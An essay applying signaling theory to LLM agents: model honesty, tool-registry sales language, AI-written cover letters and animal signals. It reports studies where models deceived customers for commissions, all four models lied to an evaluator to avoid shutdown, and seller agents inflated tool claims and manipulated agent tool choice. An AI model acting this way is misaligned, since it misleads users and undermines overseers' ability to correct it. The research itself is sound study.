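If language models reveal nearly all the information they have, a client might decide to believe them after a small correction. This looks attractive on the benchmark, where a client that took the models' messages at face value would be wrong by at most 0.12, while a perfectly rational client facing perfectly strategic senders would typically be wrong by 0.19.

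The correction works only if the client knows the bias. A message of 0.60 means 0.60 from an unbiased sender and 0.48 from one with a bias of 0.12. A client that knew only that the bias was between 0 and 0.12 could subtract 0.06 and be wrong by at most 0.06, which is still a good result. But in a real market, a client may not know even roughly how large a commission the sender earns. The benchmark's receiver learned each offset from many messages whose true states it could look up, and a client dealing with a provider for the first time has no such record. The client may be able to check some of the provider's other claims, but a game with checkable claims is different from the one described here.

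A correction would also change senders' incentives. If clients began routinely subtracting 0.12, any provider could instruct its model to add 0.24. The benchmark measured what models do by default, but a provider can write its own prompt, train the model further or write the claim by hand.

Pham (2025), in *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, tested an adviser with a hidden commission. One model played Maya, a restaurant consultant in Honolulu, and another played Alex, a tourist who wanted authentic local food. Maya knew of two restaurants. Luau was family-run, cheap and authentic. Coco was fashionable and overpriced, and paid Maya a 20% commission for every guest. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, and the consultant and tourist always came from different model families.

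Some consultants recommended Coco even without instructions to deceive, most often when the tourist trusted them fully and both could see a history of earlier consultations. In that setting, three of the four models recommended it in most trials, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 85%. Pham reports that models that chose to deceive succeeded 95 to 100% of the time. When the prompt told the consultant to put commissions first and to lie if the tourist had doubts, most models succeeded almost every time, though GPT-4o did worse in some settings.

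The default prompt was not neutral. It asked Maya to balance "business needs" against reputation, and described her as a blogger whom critics had accused of recommending only her sponsors. The tourist, Alex, had no other source of information and had to choose one of the two. So the experiment shows how little protection Alex had, but not how often a model would deceive a customer in ordinary use. Maya earned the commission whatever Alex wanted, so her recommendation was no more self-signaling than Sally's claim to high ability when the demanding job paid better. Alex should have given it no weight. But the basic version of Alex's instructions didn't mention the commission, and a coin toss would have led to Luau far more often than Claude's advice did.

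In a second game, Pham had models describe themselves. Each model read in its prompt that insecure code had left it misaligned with human values, and that another model would decide whether to deploy it or shut it down. It could confess or deceive the evaluator. All four models chose deception in every trial, and the evaluator approved three of them every time. There were only about 20 to 40 trials per model, and the prompt gave the models a reason not to confess. Still, a model's statement that it is safe isn't self-signaling if an unsafe model would prefer to be deployed.

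### When models lie without being asked

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) varied how much a model could gain by lying. Eight models, all now old, played simple games in which each player chose A or B. In the standard order, the model chose, then sent a free-form message, and then the other player chose without seeing the model's choice. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named the action the model had not taken. The main game was matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Each model played 144 trials in each condition.

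| Condition | Could a lie help the sender? | Trials with a deceptive message, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Yes | 19% |
| The same, with a reminder that lying is morally wrong | Yes | 9% |
| The same, but the other player has already chosen | No | 4% |
| A game in which every payoff is zero | No | 6% |

On average, the models lied most where lying could benefit them, but individual models varied widely. In matching pennies, Llama 3 70B lied in 71 of its 144 trials, while GPT-3.5 Turbo never lied. The reminder cut GPT-4 Turbo's lies from 23 to zero, but Llama 3 70B's only from 71 to 58.

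Taylor and Bergen also ran a stag hunt, and the results fit Aumann's argument. In 164 of the 172 deceptive trials, the model took the safe action and then told the other player it was cooperating. In the other eight, it cooperated and said it was playing safe. A receiver should therefore be more suspicious of a promise to cooperate than of an announcement that the sender will play safe.

These results seem to clash with the benchmark, where models revealed nearly everything. A habit of stating whatever answer they would prefer the receiver to act on could explain much of both. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the preferred answer moves with the truth, a receiver who knows the bias can work out the truth from the message. But if the sender prefers the same restaurant or the same job whatever the truth is, it sends the same message every time and reveals nothing. The habit can't explain everything,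 since most of the models' messages in matching pennies were not lies. But it suggests that a client should check whether the sender's preferred answer depends on the truth before considering how honest the sender's model usually is.

### Messages that change behaviour without informing

Cheap talk can affect a receiver in ways that have little to do with whether the receiver believes it. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by not cooperating, to one in which the players' interests align. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent sent the other one non-binding sentence before every round. The four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

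Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and background story, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. Cooperation and average payoffs also rose.

Most of the effect comes from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they switched in more than 90% of rounds, usually alternating mechanically between A and B, and messages broke this pattern. In the other two models, switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

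Lorè and colleagues then replayed recorded games, replacing the partner's message with different text. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4, so the content mattered, but irrelevant text produced over half of the effect. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced switching slightly more than the real message did, by 4.8 points compared with 4.4. Steadier play is therefore poor evidence that the agents were telling each other anything true.

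A larger set of games gives less reason to expect talk to help. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,880 games played by GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, with each agent told to be either cooperative or selfish. In some games the agents exchanged English sentences or numbers, and in others they received random numbers from outside or no messages at all. Messages changed how often agents cooperated, but in no predictable direction. When selfish agents played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, messages in English raised cooperation for GPT-4o but lowered it for DeepSeek-V3, to 33%, compared with more than 54% with any kind of number.

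Even meaningless messages had an effect. Two cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated only about 60% of the time in that game when the researchers' software inserted random numbers before they chose, compared with at least 85% under every other condition.

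## Sales language in tool registries

Every provider wants agents to think its tool is the best, so an agent should give that claim no weight, just as an employer should ignore applicants' claims about their own ability when all of them want the demanding job because it pays better. In practice, language models often give such claims a lot of weight.

### Two identical tools

To measure the effect, researchers take a request and a tool that can handle it, copy the tool, and change only the copy's description. The model sees both tools and calls one. Models also favour certain positions in a list, so researchers test each pair twice, once with each tool listed first. Over the two runs, a model that ignored the edit would use both tools equally often.

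Faghih and colleagues ran this test on 258 requests. They added one sentence that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged models to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of trials and the original in 10.5%, more than seven times as often. For Qwen2.5-7B the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. When the researchers also added an endorsement, a user count, a usage example and other changes, both models used the edited tool more than eleven times as often as the original.

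Belief probably explains only part of this. The sentence contains a claim and an instruction, and a model can follow the instruction, "should be called whenever possible", without believing anything about the tool's quality. Each part increased usage on its own. With GPT-4.1, a tool with a similar claim but no instruction was used 4.4 times as often as the original, and a tool with the instruction but no claim was used 3.0 times as often.

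The effect of other phrases depended on the model. Describing a tool as "actively maintained" multiplied its usage by 4.3 with GPT-4.1 but only by 1.8 with Qwen. Mentioning a famous name, as in "Trusted by OpenAI", increased usage somewhat with GPT-4.1 and hardly at all with Qwen.

Providers can also find effective wording by trial and error. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a tool's name and description, using feedback on how often an agent picked it. With five suitable tools available, the tool's share of selections rose from about 20% to between 34% and 82%, depending on the model.

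When two tools are identical, the user loses nothing whichever one the agent picks, and only the other tool's provider loses business. Picking the praised tool most of the time also doesn't show that the agent gives praise much weight. If praise raised the probability that a tool was good from 70% to just 71%, an agent with nothing else to go on should still pick the praised tool every time. To measure how much weight the agent gives praise, an experimenter has to attach it to the worse tool.

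### What praise is worth

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise both on equally good tools and on tools that could not do the job. Wang preregistered the main studies, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The studies covered 14 applications, such as weather forecasts and email, three of which stayed sealed until the analysis was final. The agents were two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The praise tests on mini covered only three of the 11 main applications.

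Both descriptions in a pair had the same functional core. Wang then added praise, a checkable specification, or neutral filler to keep the lengths equal. A script confirmed that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities.

| Change to one of two equivalent tools | Example | Nano | Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
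| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |
| First place in the list instead of second | | +72 | +72 |

The figures are in percentage points of the tool's share of picks. With all four kinds of praise, the tool's share rose from 53% to 96% of nano's picks and from 47% to 90% of mini's.

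The 9 km grid specification did no better than a single superlative. The specification deserves more weight than "world-class", which nobody can refute, because a provider that publishes a false number risks being caught by a user. This holds even though the agent couldn't check the number during the trial.

On the sealed applications, the four kinds of praise together still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but those tests could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. All the preregistered results are provisional until independent raters judge whether any of the praise makes a checkable claim, which the phrase about popularity among developers comes close to doing.

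Larger models may resist praise better. In an earlier exploratory study, Wang paired a sales-heavy description with a neutral one. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy description in about 95% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in only 68%. That description was also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, and Wang had picked applications where earlier effects were large, so these figures are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

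Models do discount some sales talk. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested product recommendations by adding persuasive text to the description of an invented brand whose specifications matched those of a real one. Text resembling evidence, such as clinical-trial claims and user testimonials, displaced the real brand 50 to 73% of the time. Overt sales pressure, such as a low-stock warning, did so only 10 to 13% of the time. The models seem to have judged the text by how much it looked like advertising. But a seller can invent a clinical trial as easily as a shortage, so an agent should distrust both.

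### Where praise misleads

In another set of trials, Wang added the praise to a tool that could not do what the user asked. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, with or without praise. But when the tool's numeric limit was too low for the request, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51% across four applications, and mini's from zero to 21% across the two of those it was tested on.

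| What the user needs | Limit of the praised tool | Limit of the other tool | Nano's wrong picks, without and with praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50%, 80% |
| 15 sources from a web search | 5 results | 20 results | 8%, 68% |
| A program that runs for 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8%, 50% |
| A meeting with 40 attendees | 5 | 100 | 5%, 35% |
| An email to 120 recipients | 3 | 500 | 0%, 20% |
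| Analysis of 250,000 rows | 1,000 rows | 10 million rows | 3%, 13% |

The program and the data analysis were sealed applications, so the 16% and 51% figures exclude them. Mini made no mistakes on either, and among the main applications it was given, it failed only on web search.

Praise did the most damage where the comparison was harder. The file and program tasks required the agent to convert units, and the web search tool fell short by only ten results. But six applications are too few to establish the cause, and Wang separated numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled all limits, praise raised nano's wrong picks by 13 points, but this result did not meet the preregistered standard for support, which also required significant effects from at least two individual kinds of praise.

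A wrong pick does more harm when the agent doesn't notice it. An email tool that accepts at most three recipients will probably return an error when it gets 120, and the agent can then try the other tool. A search tool that returns five sources instead of 15 may give no error, and the user may never learn that ten were missing.

Praise hardly helped tools that required unnecessary access to personal data, adding at most 3 points to their share. This is weaker evidence of caution than it seems, because the requests in those trials specified that the task needed no personal data, whereas the requests with numeric limits named the task without specifying which limit mattered.

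### The first tool in the list

List order changed more picks than praise did when the listings were identical. Choosing by position is reasonable when a search engine puts the best results first, but the order in these experiments was arbitrary. A provider that can influence its place in a registry may therefore gain more from doing so than from anything it writes in its listing.

The position a model favours can change with the set-up. In Wang's exploratory study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested the same model and four others in August and September 2026. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one in 92 to 100% of trials. So a registry cannot correct for listing order by learning which position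 each model favours.

A clear difference in what the tools can do overrides the habit. Li and colleagues offered two email tools, and only one had a field for copying in another person. When the task included copying someone in, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

The names of a tool's inputs also influenced the models' choices. Renaming an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id" cut its share of picks to between 1% and 10%, perhaps because the new name suggests an account number instead of an address. A provider can reword its inputs as easily as its promotional claims, but lies about inputs are easier to detect. If a tool lists a CC field it doesn't accept, the call will fail the first time an agent uses that field.

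Praise may also matter less in real listings, which differ in many ways at once. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 real interfaces in ten groups of five, where all five in a group did the same job. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a description matched the request, and promotional wording had little consistent influence. When no interface stood out, the models relied more on list order. Fifty listings are too few to rule out a moderate effect of praise, and the models were older than Wang's. Still, the result suggests that 43 points is closer to the maximum effect of praise than to its typical effect.

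### Remedies compared

A registry can list a tool's limits in structured fields, such as a separate line reading "Maximum recipients per message: 3". Wang tested this on the four main applications that have numeric limits, with and without the provider's sales text.

| How the listings appeared | Nano picked the capable tool | Mini picked the capable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with praise on the weaker tool | 49% | 89% |
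| Prose without praise | 84% | 100% (two applications) |
| Structured fields, with the sales text beside them | 75% | 87% |
| Structured fields only | 88% | 100% |

Fields without sales text worked best, but most of nano's improvement came from deleting the sales text from the prose, which raised its correct picks by 35 points. Moving the limits into fields then added only about 4. Fields matter more if a registry cannot remove the sales text. With that text still present, they raised nano's correct picks by 26 points, though they did not help mini until it was gone. Fields also weakened the effect of list order, reducing nano's preference for one list position from 71 points to 20.

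Structured information can help with safety too. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes a test in which tool descriptions stated each tool's privilege class and cost. With this information, four of the five hosted models chose needlessly powerful tools less often, by 3 to 19 percentage points. The fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had chosen such tools only 1.5% of the time without it, and its rate didn't measurably change.

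Rewriting descriptions in neutral language is a weaker way to remove sales text. Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model paraphrase every description before choosing a tool. When the sales text was a fixed paragraph of boasts, paraphrasing cut the promoted tool's share of Grok 3 Mini's choices from 89% to 23%, close to the 20% that an even split would give. When a model had refined the description over many rounds, the shares fell only to between 27% and 63%. A filter for statistically unusual text did not work, because the manipulated descriptions read as naturally as the originals.

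Telling the agent about the seller's motive had mixed results. In Wang's exploratory study, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share of picks by 26 to 34 points in four of five models, but by only 3 in DeepSeek-V3. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6 still picked the promoted tool in more than half the trials. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners reduced the promoted tool's share by 12 points in Claude and had no measurable effect in the other four models. These figures count all picks of the promoted tool, whether or not it was worse, so they are not directly comparable with the gains from structured fields.

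Blankenstein and colleagues took the final choice away from the agent. A small model listed the tools that could handle the request, and software picked one at random. Over 99% of the tools the model listed were suitable, although it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Once a tool is listed, neither praise nor list order can improve its chance of being picked.

The small model still decides which tools are capable by reading their descriptions. A provider can write "500 recipients" as easily as "world-class", in prose or in a field. Removing praise therefore leaves providers competing through capability claims. Wang notes that registries would have to verify the fields, which the study did not test.

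### When every provider advertises

Wang uses a simple model to show why providers would all adopt praise. Suppose N identical tools share traffic worth r, and praise costs a provider c. Let κ be the factor by which praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection against an unpraised rival. If everyone uses praise, each provider earns r/N − c. A provider that stops saves c, but its share of the traffic falls to 1/(κ(N − 1) + 1). It therefore does better to continue as long as

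$$c<r\left(\frac{1}{N}-\frac{1}{\kappa(N-1)+1}\right).$$

Wang estimates κ at about 23 for nano. At that value, when there are two providers, a provider profits from adding praise unless it costs more than 46% of the value of all the traffic, and adding a sentence of praise costs almost nothing. But if both providers add praise, each gets half the traffic, as before. Wang calls this a prisoner's dilemma because both would have saved the cost if neither had added praise.

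At first, good providers may praise their tools more often than bad providers do, which makes praise informative. But praise brings a bad provider as much traffic as a good one. As more bad providers notice this, the market moves towards pooling, where both kinds of provider praise their tools equally often and agents can't use praise to tell them apart. When praise takes almost no effort, providers lose little from this and agents lose more.

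In standard cheap-talk theory, receivers expect providers to praise their own tools, so they ignore the praise. A language model's habits come from its training, so it may keep responding to praise that carries no information. If it does, every provider has to keep boasting, because any provider that stops will lose traffic.

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market to see what sellers do when language models write the listings. They took ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from an online store. Before the market opened, they ran every tool on 30 products or accounts and recorded which of 12 facts, such as price or rating, it returned. Buyer agents running Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol then chose a tool for each of 360 questions, based only on the tools' descriptions.

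Each tool also had a seller agent, which could rewrite the description before each of 19 rounds. It saw a real output from its own tool, every rival's description and how often buyers had picked each tool. The researchers prompted it to get its tool selected more often and didn't mention honesty. All ten sellers in a market ran on the same model, and the researchers tried five models.

With the human vendors' original descriptions, buyers picked a tool that could answer 87 to 89% of the Amazon questions. When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, this fell to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. By the final round, the average description claimed 4.7 facts that were missing from the output its seller had seen, compared with 0.5 in the originals. The sellers had also copied the most popular listings until the descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly took whichever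 tool came first, even though both buyer models were far more capable than Wang's.

One tool in this market was a database of sellers' contact details, which was no use for answering any of the questions. Buyers ignored it until its seller agent described it as a product scraper, and then picked it up to 53 times a round. Twice the seller went back to an accurate description, and both times buyers stopped picking it until the seller copied its rivals again.

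The market did not collapse with the other four seller models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They had the same incentive, but their final descriptions averaged at most 0.8 unsupported claims. In 11 of their 16 markets, buyers ended up more successful than with the vendors' original descriptions, because the new ones named the facts that each tool returned. Theory predicts that sellers will inflate their claims when lying benefits them and nothing stops them, but here the seller models' own restraint limited the lying.

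That restraint depends on whoever writes the prompt, and a vendor with a weak tool has little reason to ask for honesty. In ten-round reruns, Tang and colleagues added a sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned. Buyers' success rate in the later rounds was 94%, compared with 41% without the sentence. It was 30% when the prompt made the seller's revenue depend entirely on being picked. GPT-5.6 Sol's sellers behaved much the same under every prompt.

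The buyers in this market had no memory of earlier questions and saw no vendor names or usage counts. A real agent that remembered which tools had failed could avoid them next time. Faghih and colleagues propose pooling such experience across agents. Tang and colleagues suggest that a platform publish, beside each tool's description, its own record of what the tool has returned, which a provider could not improve by rewriting its listing.

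## Cover letters and wasp faces: signals that a liar cannot afford

Praise carries no information once bad providers write it as readily as good ones. But some signals are harder for a bad sender to produce than for a good one, and a receiver can believe these without trusting the sender. The economist Michael Spence described this requirement in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling*, using education as his example. If able people find a degree easier to get, employers can take the degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

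### Spence's condition

Let B be what a sender gains if the receiver believes it. A signal separates good senders from bad ones when

$$c_{\text{good}}\le B\le c_{\text{bad}},$$

where the two c's are what it costs each kind of sender to produce the signal. Good senders then have a reason to send it and bad senders don't.

Suppose a client wants an agent to move its database and asks each provider for a written plan. A provider gains $100 if the client believes it is good. A good provider knows such databases and can write a page for $2, while a bad one has to look everything up and spends $5. A 30-page plan costs the good provider $60 and the bad one $150, so only the good one writes it. The client could learn that the provider is good from receiving the plan, even without understanding it.

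If a language model cuts the bad provider's cost to $1 a page, the plan costs it $30 and brings in $100, so every provider sends one. The good provider's plan is as good as before, but it is no longer evidence that the provider is good, and the client is back to its prior belief.

Asking for more pages helps only while a page costs the bad provider more than the good one. At the original costs, any plan of 20 to 50 pages separates the two, and a 20-page plan costs the good provider $40. If software cut the bad provider's cost per page only to $2.50, rather than to $1, the client would have to ask for 40 pages, and the good provider would pay $80 to prove the same thing.

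The signal can still work when writing gets cheaper. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, point out that if AI halves both costs, some difference between them remains, but the signal works only for smaller rewards. The 30-page plan would then cost $30 and $75. It would still separate providers competing for a $50 gain, but not for a $100 one.

A signal can also work when it costs everyone the same, if good senders gain more from being believed. Suppose a registry charges $50 for a listing. A good provider keeps its customers and earns $100 from them. A bad one loses each customer after the first job and earns $30, so only the good provider will pay the fee.

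### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a market in which language models made a signal almost effortless to produce. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The site gave them records of about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which wrote a proposal at the click of a button, and employers could not see who had used it.

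To measure how well each letter fitted its job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score it on nine criteria. Five covered tailoring, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post, and counted double. The other four covered general quality, such as grammar and tone. A letter that nearly duplicated another by the same worker got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

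Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Applicants took only about a minute and a half, on average, from opening the job post to applying. Even that small effort could deter a weak applicant, probably because a single application was worth so little when the average job attracted 29.

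Employers valued tailoring, but before ChatGPT, higher scores for general quality had no measurable effect on hiring once tailoring was taken into account. A worker could polish one letter and send it to a hundred employers, but had to tailor each letter separately.

| | Before ChatGPT | After 26 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
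| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a letter one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| The same for a reputation score one standard deviation better | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Extra chance of a five-star finish per point of letter score | 1.7 percentage points | None |

Employers therefore responded 42% less to a better letter, or almost two thirds less per point of score. They put more weight on reputation instead.

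The letters' scores varied more than before, but the letters stopped being evidence of effort. Among letters written with the site's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower. Time spent on an application still predicted finishing the job with a five-star rating, but employers couldn't observe that time.

The number of applications per job more than doubled between the two periods, and other things may have changed too, so comparing them can mislead. But the timing suggests that language models were the cause. The same workers' scores jumped when the site introduced its tool, and employers' response to the letters weakened after ChatGPT's release and again after the tool arrived.

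Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used the introduction of the same tool to isolate its effect. Workers with access wrote more tailored letters and got more replies from employers, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. In Spence's terms, the tool made signaling easier for bad senders by more than it did for good ones. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants' letters improved most, but this did not lead to more interviews, because the gains were concentrated in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

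AI could in principle have the opposite effect. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an empiricrafting interview about his own research, the economist Bo Cowgill says that generative AI makes signals less informative under some conditions and more revealing of skill under others. If skilled people gained most from the tools, the gap between how easily skilled and unskilled people can produce a signal would widen.

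### Who got hired

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without letters, so that employers saw only workers' prices, reputations and other visible facts. They couldn't measure the effect by comparing the workers hired before and after ChatGPT, because language models had also changed the work itself.

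In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Visible facts about workers explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were a poor substitute for the letters. More able workers also tended to have higher costs, so they were less likely to be hired when employers chose on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers as a group gained slightly because they saved more on wages than they lost from weaker hires, so they may have little reason to repair the signal.

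The simulation shows what would happen if letters lost all their value, but in the real market they lost only part of it. The model also infers workers' "ability" from their effort and prices, without testing it directly.

### When imitation gets cheaper

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models how senders respond when they can buy AI help that the receiver cannot see. Weaker senders save more effort by using it, so they start using it for less demanding letters than able senders do. Over some range, a weak sender with AI can improve a letter more easily than an able sender working by hand. A slightly better letter then doesn't prove ability, and an able sender has to write a much better one to stand out. If the extra effort outweighs the benefit of being recognized, both kinds of sender may send letters of the same quality.

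The result can be wasteful even if the letters still reveal who is able. As in the 40-page plan, easier imitation forces able senders to produce more, and the extra work can outweigh what AI saves. Companies selling AI help may even profit from improving it for weak senders, because this can push able senders to buy more.

Vaccari also considers evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Able senders do best to rely on the trial first and use the letter only to make up any shortfall. If the trial is so demanding that a weak sender would gain nothing by faking it, the letter becomes unnecessary. This conclusion assumes that able senders have a bigger advantage in trials than in writing, which Vaccari doesn't test with data.

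### Wasps that attack bluffers

A paper wasp's facial markings take almost no resources to grow, yet they are a fairly reliable sign of rank. In *Polistes dominulus*, about ten queens share a colony, and those with more numerous and wavier black spots tend to be larger and rank higher. Biologists wanted to know why weak wasps with the markings of strong ones don't take over, since such wasps might be expected to do well.

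Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested this in 2004 by repainting wasps' faces with model-aeroplane paint. Milius reports in *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots* that the pair made some faces look higher in rank and others lower. As a control, they painted other wasps without changing the pattern. Fights with the control wasps were normal, but fights between an unaltered wasp and one with an altered face lasted unusually long.

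The control shows that the paint did not cause the fights, but not whether the wasps were reacting to a false signal or just to an unfamiliar face. A later experiment, described in Scientific American's *Paper Wasps Punish Phonies* (2010), also changed behaviour, using a hormone that made wasps more aggressive. Rivals repeatedly bullied wasps that looked intimidating but behaved submissively. Wasps with gentle faces that behaved aggressively had trouble getting rivals to submit. Wasps given both the face and the behaviour of a strong wasp had neither problem, so the mismatch seems to provoke the attacks.

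Attacking a bluffer takes effort, so a wasp needs a reason to do it. Tibbetts argues that a wasp that tests its rival may discover that the face is false and win a contest it would otherwise have conceded. Testing works best in long contests over something valuable, where the wasps can test each other repeatedly. Tibbetts, Skaldina and colleagues (2011) found in *Geographic Variation in the Status Signals of Polistes dominulus Paper Wasps* that the badges differ between regions, so they may not work equally well everywhere.

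### Must an honest signal be expensive?

For decades, most biologists explained honest signals by their cost. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a handicap, and that peahens can trust it because a weak male could not survive with it. He later extended this handicap principle to all signals and argued that waste makes them reliable. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) quotes him as writing that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

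The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model that he believed confirmed it. In his main example, a male of quality q, a number between 0 and 1, chooses how strongly to advertise, a. His fitness is

$$w=p^{r}q^{a},$$

where $q^a$ is his chance of survival and $p^r$ is his success with females, which rises with p, their response to the advertisement. The constant r sets how much that response matters.

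Suppose two males, with qualities 0.7 and 0.5, each raise a from 1 to 2. The better male's chance of survival falls from 0.70 to 0.49, a loss of 30%, while the weaker male's falls from 0.50 to 0.25, a loss of 50%. If the stronger display raises mating success by 60%, the better male's fitness rises by 12% and the weaker male's falls by 20%.

Penn and Számadó accept this model but argue that Grafen misread it. The weaker male stays honest because exaggerating would harm him more than it helped him. The better male's display is an efficient investment, and the model doesn't require him to waste anything.

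Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, had already shown that an honest signal can have no cost. In their simplest example, an animal can claim any quality up to its true one at no cost but dies if it claims more, so every animal reports its quality exactly. They also proved that honest signals can have almost no cost under smoother, less extreme penalties, provided that the cost rises steeply enough just above the truth.

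Spence's condition allows for this, because it sets no minimum for the good sender's cost. The word "costly" has caused much of the confusion. Some biologists use "costly signaling" to mean that faking would be costly, which includes honest signals that are free. *A general signalling theory* (Számadó, Zachar and Penn, 2025) proposes dropping the term and speaking instead of trade-offs, which differ between strong and weak senders. It cites an experiment with human players in which signals were honest whenever senders faced such trade-offs, whether honest signaling cost money, was free or brought a profit.

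The critics' logic is right. A receiver should ask what a liar would lose by sending the signal, and an honest sender's spending is not evidence in itself. A provider that spends a million dollars on advertising has shown little if a bad provider would also have earned back the same million. Whether particular animals' signals are wasteful is a separate question, and Penn and Számadó find no good evidence that they are.

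### Production costs and punishment

Lachmann and colleagues explain why peacocks and sparrows need different signals. A male sparrow's black bib signals fighting ability and takes little effort to grow, but a rival that doubts the signal can test it by starting a fight. A peahen cannot test a male's genes before mating, and by the time his offspring reveal them it is too late to punish him. The burden of growing the tail therefore has to be what deters bluffing.

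A signal that is trusted because it is hard to produce can fail when an invention makes it easier, and every sender has a reason to look for one. Cover letters failed this way. Punishing bluffers keeps a signal reliable for longer, because the receivers decide how severe the punishment is and have little reason to reduce it.

But punishment can hit honest senders by mistake. Let F be the penalty, d the chance that a receiver catches a false sender, and e the chance that it wrongly punishes an honest one. If the signal itself is free, Spence's condition becomes

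$$eF\le B\le dF,\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{B}{d}\le F\le\frac{B}{e}.$$

Suppose a sender gains $100 from being believed (B), and receivers punish 25% of false claims (d) and 5% of honest ones (e). Any penalty from $400 to $2,000 will then deter false senders without deterring honest ones. At $400, an honest sender loses $20 on average to mistaken penalties. If receivers punished honest senders as often as false ones, no penalty would deter only the false ones. Lachmann and colleagues make the same point about sparrows. If birds often misread one another's badges, they will have many harmful fights even when every badge is honest.

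### Signals that nobody can fake

The reliability of an index, such as a server's response time, doesn't depend on the effort of producing it or on punishment for faking it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper applied the term to animal signals. A standard example is the roar of a red deer stag, whose pitch structure depends on the length of the stag's vocal tract and therefore on his size.

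Számadó and colleagues doubt that this is a separate explanation. They say that the proposed constraints remain untested, and that it is hard to tell whether an animal is unable to fake a signal or would just be worse off if it did. Even a real constraint had to evolve, and something has to stop later generations from evolving a way around it.

For software, it matters whether a signal is impossible to fake or only unprofitable to fake, because prices change quickly. A plan that cost $150 to fake may cost $1 next year, while a very short response time will stay impossible to fake from far away. But software's few indices prove only narrow facts. A very fast reply shows that a nearby machine answered one question, and the provider could still send the next, with the client's data, to a machine on another continent.

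### Partly honest signals

A signal can still be useful if bad senders lose something by sending it, but less than B. Kevin Zollman, Carl Bergstrom and Simon Huttegger (2013) studied equilibria in which all good senders use such a signal, some bad ones do too, and receivers act on it only some of the time.

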